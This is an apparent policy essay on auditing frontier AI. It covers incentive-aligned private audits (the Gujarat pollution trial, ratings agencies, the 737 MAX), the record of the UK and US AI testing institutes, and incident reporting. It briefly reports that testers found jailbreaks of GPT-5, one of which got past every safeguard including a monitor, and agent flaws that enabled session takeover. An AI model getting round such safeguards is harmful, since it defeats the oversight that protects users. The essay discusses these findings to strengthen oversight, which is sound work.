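*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for private auditing. It proposes that private auditors examine developers' confidential information, so that the public doesn't have to rely on companies' own claims or on governments having enough expertise. The paper appeared as Brundage launched AVERI, a non-profit institute that campaigns for outside audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

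Brundage and colleagues don't assume that auditors will be honest, so they want auditors to disclose their financial ties and staff to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. They also propose standard contract terms, which would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

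### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 many of its most polluting factories have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's air and wastewater, and sends a report to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

Gujarat already licensed these auditors. Each four-person team needed relevant science degrees and had to be recertified by the board every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for false reports, and it could close a polluting plant or cut off its electricity. On paper, these rules were stricter than the Illinois audit law for AI.

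Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the system worked badly (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly $800. Some auditors apparently no longer took all the measurements.

With the board's help, the researchers ran a two-year trial at all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities. They changed the rules for about half the plants, chosen at random.

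| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the auditor** | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| **Who paid** | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed fee of about $900 |
| **Who re-checked the readings** | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% without warning |
| **Reward for accuracy** | None | In the second year, fees from $700 to $1,050 depending on accuracy |

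Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at plants under the ordinary rules. Auditors there had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 56% were. For dust, auditors had reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Many auditors had apparently invented numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

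Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The dust readings show that some auditors still cheated, because 39% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported higher pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

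About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, and in fewer than 10% where it was slightly above the limit.

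The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary rules raised that group's average, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

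This is the strongest causal evidence in the debate. Random selection made the two groups of plants comparable, someone other than the auditor measured the true pollution, and the researchers traced the effect through to the plants' emissions. An inquiry into a single disaster is weaker evidence because it can't show what would have happened with a different auditor.

The researchers tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. Duflo and colleagues also think the changes depended on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

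### From waste water to AI models

Re-checks worked in Gujarat because two competent testers should get similar numbers from the same waste water, and the law sets a limit. Many AI risks have no agreed measurement or limit. In August 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was still asking who would decide what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). UK AISI considers the science not mature enough for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

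If two teams disagree about whether a model could help someone make a weapon, one may be dishonest, or just worse at drawing out what the model can do. An auditor whose pay depended on matching a second team's results would have a reason to copy that team's mistakes. Re-checks could still catch the crude fraud found in Gujarat, because a second team could check the records to see whether the auditor ran the tests it described, and could repeat the automated ones.

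The second team would also need the same version of the model. In Gujarat, the typical re-check came ten days after the audit, and a developer can alter a model in less time. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) warns that small changes to a product can override its safety features, so a test of one version may reveal little about the version the public uses.

Changing who pays would also improve AI auditing less than it improved pollution auditing, because even an evaluator funded by charitable grants needs the developer's permission to examine unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on confidential information. An evaluator that wants to be invited back therefore has a reason to be tactful, even if it receives no money from the developer. A central fund would work better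 if auditors also had a legal right of access.

The Gujarat board could punish plants, but AISI can't block a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that testing is meaningless unless regulators can stop a dangerous release. The trial gives this view some support, since pollution fell where the threat of punishment was greatest. But "meaningless" is too strong, because developers sometimes act on bad results voluntarily. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI fixed more than a dozen weaknesses that AISI had found in it, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

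AI auditors also have few potential clients, which makes each one more valuable. In an invented example, an auditor has three developers as clients and expects each to bring in £10m over the next five years. One developer deserves a bad report but will leave if it gets one. If the auditor reports honestly, it keeps £20m from the other two. If it lies, it keeps all £30m unless someone discovers the lie, in which case it loses its licence and the full £30m. Honesty has the higher expected income only if the chance of discovery is more than one in three. With 300 equally valuable clients, that threshold would fall to one in 300.

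### Mortgage ratings, the 737 MAX and PIP implants

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A bank could show a deal to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. Regulations limited many investors to highly rated securities, so a generous rating was valuable even if it was wrong. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

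Much of this could have been honest error, since the agencies badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest payment mattered too. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged mortgage-related and similar securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients.

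In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to these securities, much as the researchers had assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law only required a study of the idea, and issuers still choose which agency rates their securities.

In aviation, the conflict of interest was inside the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. The 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react when the software activated by mistake, a delay the company recognised could be catastrophic. A House of Representatives investigation found that Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this result, but the FAA had no record of being told. Two 737 MAX crashes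 in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

The investigation also reported on a 2016 company survey in which 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure. Boeing selected these people, paid them and managed their careers, which gave it more power over them than a client has over an outside auditor. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve new representatives and banning managers from interfering with their work.

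A paid inspector can fail without being lenient, by missing what the company hides. Many medical devices need a certificate from a notified body before they can be sold in the European Union. A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that a government has authorised to assess products. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to assess its breast implants. From 2001 PIP filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone. Its staff knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. TÜV Rheinland reviewed the company's paperwork and quality procedures but didn't test the implants.

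French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then roughly 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. An inspector assigned at random and paid a fixed fee might also have missed the fraud if it had announced its visits and looked at the same documents. The EU's 2017 rules therefore require notified bodies to make surprise inspections at least once every five years.

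AI auditors face a similar risk of deception. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information the company gives them. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often paid inspectors fail.

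### Why Underwriters Laboratories works

Manufacturers of electrical goods also choose and pay the company that certifies their products, and the results are widely trusted. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in Chicago in 1894, when fire insurers paid for tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers later took over the cost, and they now pay UL to test each product and then for permission to print the UL mark on it.

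UL's early backers lost money when a certified product caught fire, so they wanted accurate results. Today many shops and building inspectors look for its mark or a rival's, and they would have little use for a mark that bad products could carry. UL's inspectors make unannounced visits to factories to check that goods on the production line match the sample that passed. Another laboratory can repeat the tests, and buyers soon complain about a dangerous toaster. UL also has thousands of clients, so losing one would do it little harm, as with the auditor with 300 clients in the invented example.

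The US workplace safety agency decides which laboratories may certify equipment used at work, so this private system also has a public supervisor. Nobody has tested it with a trial like Gujarat's, and homes also became safer for other reasons, including better wiring and smoke alarms. But UL's history suggests that a certifier can be paid by its clients and still be useful if other people can detect its mistakes and have a reason to care. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

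Some AI audits could work this way, such as those that check whether a system leaks customers' files. But audits of the risk of rare disasters would have the same weakness as regulatory markets, because an auditor's mistakes could stay hidden for years.

### Which tests need public staff

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to divide auditing work between the two. They studied nine systems of oversight, mostly American. These covered aircraft, medical software, radio devices, large online platforms, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, in power grids and among defence contractors. For each, they asked who develops the tests, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

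In the first of the method's three steps, a government asks how critical an audit is. An audit is more critical if a failure could badly hurt outsiders, if the risks are poorly understood, if claims are expensive to verify, or if the auditor would see sensitive information. Critical audits need an independent auditor, either a public body or one that a public body appoints.

The second step is to ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could acquire them. Private firms become more useful as the number of audits grows. The US communications regulator, for example, couldn't test every new radio device itself, so it supervises private laboratories that do.

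In the third step, the government matches the auditor to the task. Stein and colleagues would let a company choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

For AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model, such as access to its internal workings. Outside experts and the developer's staff could join the testing team. Private auditors, accredited and supervised by a public body, could handle most checks of a company's management and security, along with simpler tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can evaluate risks to national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge.

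Stein and colleagues describe how industries divide auditing between public and private bodies, but they acknowledge that they didn't measure which arrangements are most effective. They cite aviation as an example of heavy public involvement, yet the FAA left important judgements about the 737 MAX to Boeing's employees. They also scored each industry from 1 to 3 on factors including risk, public concern and market concentration. Accounting averaged 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while AI could score from 1.7 to 2.86. Someone who thinks AI's risks are modest could give it a low score and use the same method to justify mostly private auditing.

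To estimate how many people a public body would need, the paper counted the US officials who do or oversee audits in seven of the industries. It then scaled those numbers to an AI industry with $25bn in annual revenue, its estimate for US generative AI in 2024.

| Industry | Public audit staff | Staff if scaled to $25bn in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
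| Power-grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Fewer than 30 |
| Radio devices | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |
| Accounting | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

Stein and colleagues concluded that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditors if AI proved as critical as aviation or nuclear power. They call the figures rough. The nuclear estimate is especially uncertain, because it multiplies a staff of about 40 by more than 40 to adjust for how little is spent on nuclear cybersecurity. Revenue is also, as they acknowledge, a poor guide to how much testing is needed, because a developer could double its sales without releasing another model.

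The paper also estimated from the bottom up that, if the risks were high, each of four demanding kinds of model test would take 10 to 100 person-months by about 2025 to 2027. Testing one model would then take 40 to 400 person-months. A body with 100 people testing full time could examine 3 to 30 models a year.

Outside testing was rare when the paper came out in 2024. Since then, AISI has evaluated more than 30 advanced models, according to CEPA, and Illinois has passed its audit law. AISI's technical staff of just over 100 is still at the bottom of the range for medical devices. The industry has also grown, and the paper's staffing estimates rise in proportion to industry revenue. At $100bn in revenue, the aviation ratio would imply about 2,900 staff.

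### Who selects, who pays and who re-checks

The evidence is clearest on how auditors are selected. Gujarat's auditors were licensed, qualified and limited in how long they could serve a client, but they still reported what the plants wanted when the plants could choose them. Licensing AI auditors would probably have the same weakness if developers could choose freely among them. A public body could instead assign auditors from an approved list, after checking that they had the right skills and no ties to the developer.

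Auditors should be paid from a common fund, at a fixed rate that covers the cost of doing the work properly. An auditor who is paid too little has an incentive to skip tests, even if the developer has no control over the fee.

Someone else should repeat a random sample of each auditor's work without warning, and bad results should affect the auditor's pay or licence. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the non-profit body that has overseen American accounting firms since 2002. The new body would write standards for the government to approve, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A public institute could also do this repeat testing. Repeating one audit in five would take far fewer staff than doing them all, and would still give officials experience of testing.

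Government employees don't need to carry out every audit. In the Gujarat trial, private audit firms became much more honest once their incentives changed, and colleges did the re-checks. The trial didn't compare private firms with government inspectors, so it doesn't show which would do better. For tests that involve secret intelligence, the reason to use public staff is their access to information rather than their honesty.

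The evidence also doesn't show how long an auditor should stay with one developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works, as an AI auditor probably would. But a longer assignment gives the auditor and the developer more time to become friendly. The re-checkers could also become too friendly with the auditors, and the two-year study in Gujarat was too short to show whether they would.

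## What government testing institutes have achieved, and what they depend on

Developers don't choose or pay the staff of a government testing institute, so those staff have less reason to please them than Gujarat's auditors had to please the factories. But an institute still depends on developers to hand over their models, and on its government to fund it and let it report what it finds. In 2026 Britain's AISI had trouble getting models from developers, and America's CAISI had trouble getting funding and permission to report its findings.

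### The two institutes compared

The figures for AISI in this table come mostly from the UK AISI website and the annual report of the science department that used to run it, DSIT (2026). Those for CAISI come mostly from Edwards and Transformer.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| **Place in government** | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| **Budget** | About £66m a year | About $15m in 2026 |
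| **Staff** | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff | Less than a third as many as AISI |
| **Power over developers** | None | None |
| **Access to models** | Voluntary agreements with the major developers | Voluntary agreements with several developers; some classified testing |
| **Tests completed** | More than 30 models by mid-2026 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
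| **What it publishes** | Research papers, a report on trends in AI, free test software | Guidance; its model assessments reportedly stopped in June 2026 |

AISI counts models and CAISI counts evaluations. A single model may go through several evaluations, so these totals don't show that CAISI has done more testing.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, Computer Weekly reported. This removed one conflict of interest, because AISI's former department had been promoting Britain's assurance industry. It also brought AISI closer to the prime minister, whose AI adviser, Jade Leung, has also served as AISI's chief technology officer. Being closer gives AISI influence but could make unwelcome findings harder to publish. Parliament could guard against this by questioning the institute, but in September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that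 it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it had requested.

### What each institute has to spend

Press comparisons often exaggerate the gap between the British and American testing institutes' budgets. Mint compared AISI's £66m a year with $10m for its American equivalent, a ratio of almost nine to one at $1.33 to the pound.

The $10m comes from the 2026 spending agreement, in which Congress set aside at least $55m for NIST's work on AI, including "up to" $10m for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. CAISI also has a $10m loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Adding half of the loan gives Transformer's figure of about $15m for this year and reduces the ratio to about six to one. NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's existing funding at $11m, perhaps because NIST can add money from its wider AI budget.

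The British figures don't match exactly either. AISI's website gives its funding as £66m per financial year, while DSIT's accounts show £240m for the institute over the four years from April 2026, an average of £60m a year. Unless AISI also receives money from outside the department's research budget, its funding will average about 9% less than the website's figure, even before inflation.

AISI's cash budget does not include its priority access to public computing facilities that cost more than £1.5bn. But not all of the budget pays for tests, because the institute also gives more than £15m in grants to outside researchers.

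Computing power matters because a cheap test can miss some of a model's capabilities. AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests may understate cyber risks and that the most informative tests may be expensive (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An institute with CAISI's budget may have to choose between testing fewer models and testing them less thoroughly.

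### What the tests changed

Developers usually publish a safety report, called a system card, with each new model. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 records that AISI found several ways to make the model answer requests it should refuse. A separate monitor caught most of the answers, but one method got past every layer of protection. OpenAI wrote that it was fixing the flaw.

CAISI has had similar successes. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that the centre had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An outsider who combined them with another kind of attack could have taken over the user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

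Since then, AISI's work has been more visible than CAISI's. According to Transformer, the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list multiple weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported others privately, since some of its testing is classified, but outsiders can't judge that work.

These cases are good evidence that public testers can find flaws the developers' own staff missed, and that developers will fix them without a legal order. They don't show that only a government could have found these flaws. Private evaluators such as METR also test models before release, and nobody has compared public and private testers on the same models under the same conditions.

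The number of vulnerabilities found is a poor measure of success, though ministers cite it. Narayan (2026) told Parliament that AISI's testing had identified a large number of them. That number would rise if AISI's testers became more skilled, but also if developers' safeguards got worse.

AISI's results have also helped people who don't build models. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the UK government wrote an open letter to business leaders about cyber threats. AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable of cyberattacks than any model it had previously assessed. It also estimated that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with eight previously. A company that had never heard of AISI could use this warning to decide how quickly to improve its defences. A private auditor working for Anthropic might have reached the same result, but it would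 have needed its client's permission to publish it.

Testing didn't prevent one of the best-known failures. In May 2026 the MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that AISI's pre-release analysis of models hadn't stopped xAI's chatbot, Grok, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. She asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The minister replied that many of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. AISI concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and it can't block a product, so this failure reflects its remit and powers more than its testers' skill.

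CAISI's findings have had little effect on some important American decisions. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's latest model days before the US administration forced it offline with export controls. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and CAISI's evaluations had little influence on it.

### CAISI's director and its missing reports

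In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI, four days after he started. Burns was a well-regarded former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company.

Few people understand advanced models without having worked for a developer, and several of AISI's leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It is reasonable to worry about such people testing their former employer's models, and the usual remedy is to keep them out of decisions about that employer. If the White House removed Burns because it disliked Anthropic, his successors have learned that their jobs may depend on which companies the president's staff favour. A director in that position would find it risky to publish good results for a developer the staff dislike, or bad results for one they favour.

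The removal did not stop the testing. In May, under its new head, Chris Fall, CAISI signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The same month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing the agreements, without explanation.

In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. ABC News separately reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Transformer's reporters may be more sympathetic to CAISI than to the White House, because their publication's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for AI safety work. But the ABC report makes it unlikely that they misread a routine delay.

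Full details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, so AISI publishes general findings and leaves out the dangerous parts. Stopping publication of all assessments also withholds results that would not help an attacker, such as comparisons of models' reliability. CAISI still produces evaluations at public expense, but the results have become a club good, available only to those given access.

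### Seventeen days in September and October

A minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was among the few organisations to have Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI didn't get the next version, Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which AISI wrote that, when it released the model, Anthropic made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access.

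On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The aim was to make sure the systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Although it was only a request, the companies had good reason to comply, because earlier in the year the same administration had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

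The White House then restored the UK's access after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the interruption may have been longer or shorter.

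The extent of the loss is also uncertain, because officials have confirmed only that AISI missed Mythos 5.1. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google wasn't one of the two companies in the reported request, so his announcement doesn't establish that AISI can now test Anthropic's newest models. He also cautioned that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

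In this case, the British government supported AISI and lobbied for it, but no major AI developer is based in Britain, and the US government has more power over American developers than the British government does.

### Alternatives to voluntary access

| Arrangement | Who would test | Must developers take part? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June | Federal agencies | No | Signed; it tells agencies to design the scheme |
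| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | Yes, for the models it covers | Introduced on 10 November; before House committees in mid-November |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI | No | Approved by the House Science Committee on 25 June |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, or experts it appoints | Yes | Commission's powers apply from 2 August 2026 |

The executive order keeps testing voluntary. It directs agencies to design a framework in which developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk. It also states that the framework doesn't authorise compulsory licences or permits. The September request fits this sequence, in which American agencies get models before partners such as AISI. If that became normal practice, AISI could keep its access but receive models too late to influence their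 release.

The American AI Security Act would make reviews compulsory, and the Commerce Department would write the regulations for them. Before releasing a covered model, or after changing it substantially, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

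That deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but it means an understaffed agency would let models through unchecked. Stein and colleagues estimate that reviewing a model takes at least 40 person-months, so a 30-day review would occupy at least 40 people. If three developers submitted models in the same month, the agency would need more testers than AISI has.

Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's two sponsors, argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His point about clearances is stronger, because a government can pay private firms to expand but can't safely show them all its intelligence. The NSA's secrecy is also a drawback, because the agency could force a developer to fix a dangerous model without telling anyone else what was wrong with it. The public would be protected but would learn little.

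The AI Security and Innovation Act would put CAISI into law. The centre's duties currently have no specific basis in statute, so an administration could drop them. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20m a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100m, but withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should have more powers or leave NIST.

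An authorisation doesn't provide money, which Congress has to appropriate separately. The administration has asked for $28m for CAISI in 2027, more than the bill would authorise, while the same budget would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844m to $729m. The request would more than double the centre's budget, although the administration removed its head in April and reportedly stopped its assessments in June. According to Gates and Szakal, the money would help to speed up AI innovation, spread American AI abroad, analyse Chinese models and test for cyber, chemical and biological threats. Some of these aims fit Altvater's fourth function of the state, helping national business on the world market.

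The House Appropriations Committee (2026) reported its version of the 2027 spending bill on 15 May. The bill would give NIST's laboratories $725m, slightly less than the administration requested, but that total doesn't specify CAISI's share. The Senate Appropriations Committee has its own version, and its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields of research it supports. The two chambers have to agree on a single bill before CAISI can count on an increase. Until then, Congress usually funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level, which would leave the centre with about $10m and the rest of its loan.

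The European Commission already has the legal power that AISI and CAISI lack. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer has obeyed the law, if the developer's documents don't settle this, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

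These powers are designed for checks and investigations, and they don't require the Commission to test every model before release. They are only a few months old, so their results can't yet be compared with AISI's. To use them well, the Commission will have to build or hire the kind of testing team that Britain already has.

Britain could pass a similar law. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would receive statutory powers, the minister restated the government's view that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The events of September strengthen the case for such a law but show its limits. If Parliament required developers to give AISI every model before selling it in Britain, and Washington then forbade a developer to share one, the developer would probably keep that model out of Britain, and AISI still couldn't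 test it. The EU has the same problem, though its larger market gives developers a stronger reason to ask Washington for an exception.

### More powers, or less reliance on governments?

Supporters of public testing can read this record as a success held back by weak laws and, in the American case, too little money. AISI recruited skilled people at below private-sector salaries, found flaws that developers then fixed, and gave businesses a warning that no developer had to pay for. CAISI also found serious flaws when it had the chance. On this reading, governments should give both institutes a legal right to test models and give CAISI a budget closer to AISI's.

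Defenders of private supply can point to the same year as evidence that public testers are unreliable. The White House removed one institute's head, reportedly suppressed its reports, and asked developers to withhold models from the other. None of this was a response to bad testing. The pressure came from politicians, whereas Stigler expected industries to capture their regulators. Being free of developers' money didn't protect either institute.

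More money would not have prevented any of the three episodes. Putting CAISI into law would make it harder to abolish, but a president could still replace its head unless Congress restricted that power. A duty to publish findings within a fixed time, except for details that would help an attacker, would address the June halt more directly. A compulsory review like the one in the American AI Security Act would secure access for American officials but not for British ones.

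Private testers would not have escaped all of this pressure. When the administration blocked Anthropic from releasing its models to foreign nationals, a London firm such as Apollo Research would have been in the same position as AISI. American evaluators such as METR are safer from export controls, but they still need the developer's invitation. Private testers can at least choose their own directors, and no government department decides whether they publish, although a developer's confidentiality terms may prevent them from publishing.

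The evidence also comes from only two institutes, and the US government, under a single president, was responsible for all three episodes. A different administration might leave CAISI alone, but a testing institute has to survive changes of government to be a dependable supplier. The Atomic Energy Commission's treatment of its own safety advisers in 1956 suggests that the problem isn't new.

One practical response is to have several institutes under different governments, alongside private testers, even if some repeat each other's work. After CAISI's assessments reportedly stopped in June, AISI could still publish its own. Having several institutes protects the public better against one government's secrecy than against a loss of access to models, because the British and American institutes both depend heavily on models from a few American companies.

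## Do companies report incidents without a public system?

Testing institutes look only for the dangers their staff have thought of, so some failures come to light after a model's release or during the tests themselves. The developer usually knows most about what happened. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledged incidents, so companies sometimes do this without a government forcing them to. But in the best-documented case, the victim went public before the developer had worked out that its own AI agents were responsible.

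American aviation has two public bodies for learning from failure. One collects reports of mistakes, most of which hurt nobody, and the other investigates crashes.

### Why a space agency collects pilots' mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

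The other airline was United, and it had also told the aviation regulator, the FAA. Linda Connell, who later ran the reporting system created in response to the crash, said the FAA hadn't known what to do with the information. Her account is in *Safety through confidentiality*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association.

The FAA opened its own reporting scheme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. Pilots had reason to avoid it, because the FAA can suspend their licences. Their union told the FAA that a different body would have to receive the reports. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but doesn't regulate airlines, to take over. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work under NASA in April 1976, with funding from the FAA.

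Suppose a pilot drifts off an assigned altitude, nobody is hurt, and the pilot sends NASA a report. At least two analysts read it, and if the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They remove anything that could identify the pilot, and if they add the report to the public database, the airport appears as "ZZZ". AOPA reported in 2018 that the system had never revealed a reporter's identity. At the time, 28 employees of a private contractor did the work, so the FAA was providing a collective good that the contractor produced.

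The pilot also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but according to NASA it waives the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot filed the report within ten days, and the FAA hadn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Reports of accidents and crimes aren't protected, and NASA passes them on with the names attached. Connell said about 42% of reports had nothing to do with broken rules, so immunity isn't the only reason people file them.

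NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first and about 8,800 a month in 2023, when the yearly total was 106,087, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It has now received over 2.3 million reports. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

These figures are good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes to a body that can't punish them, but weaker evidence that the system improves safety. NASA credits the reports with contributing to the 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit at critical moments, but accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. A rise in reports could also mean either that there are more hazards or that people are more willing to report them.

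### The board that can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents by examining wreckage and flight recorders, and it can compel people to hand over records and testify. But it can't write rules or fine anyone, and American law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Airlines and manufacturers take part in its investigations, partly because this gives them access to what the investigators learn.

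The board's weakness is that others can ignore its advice. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The board later made 50 recommendations, and in September 2026 it judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, according to Ryan's *NTSB* (2026), an article on the aviation site AVweb. The FAA hasn't committed to requiring equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them, although the board's simulations suggested that it could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact. The FAA has acted on other concerns, for example by reviewing helicopter routes in several cities.

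NASA learns about mistakes that didn't cause a crash and that perhaps only one person noticed, but it can't force anyone to report or demand the evidence to check a report. The NTSB can obtain evidence that people would rather hide, but usually only after something has gone badly wrong. Its investigators learned of United's near miss while investigating the TWA crash.

### What nine industries report

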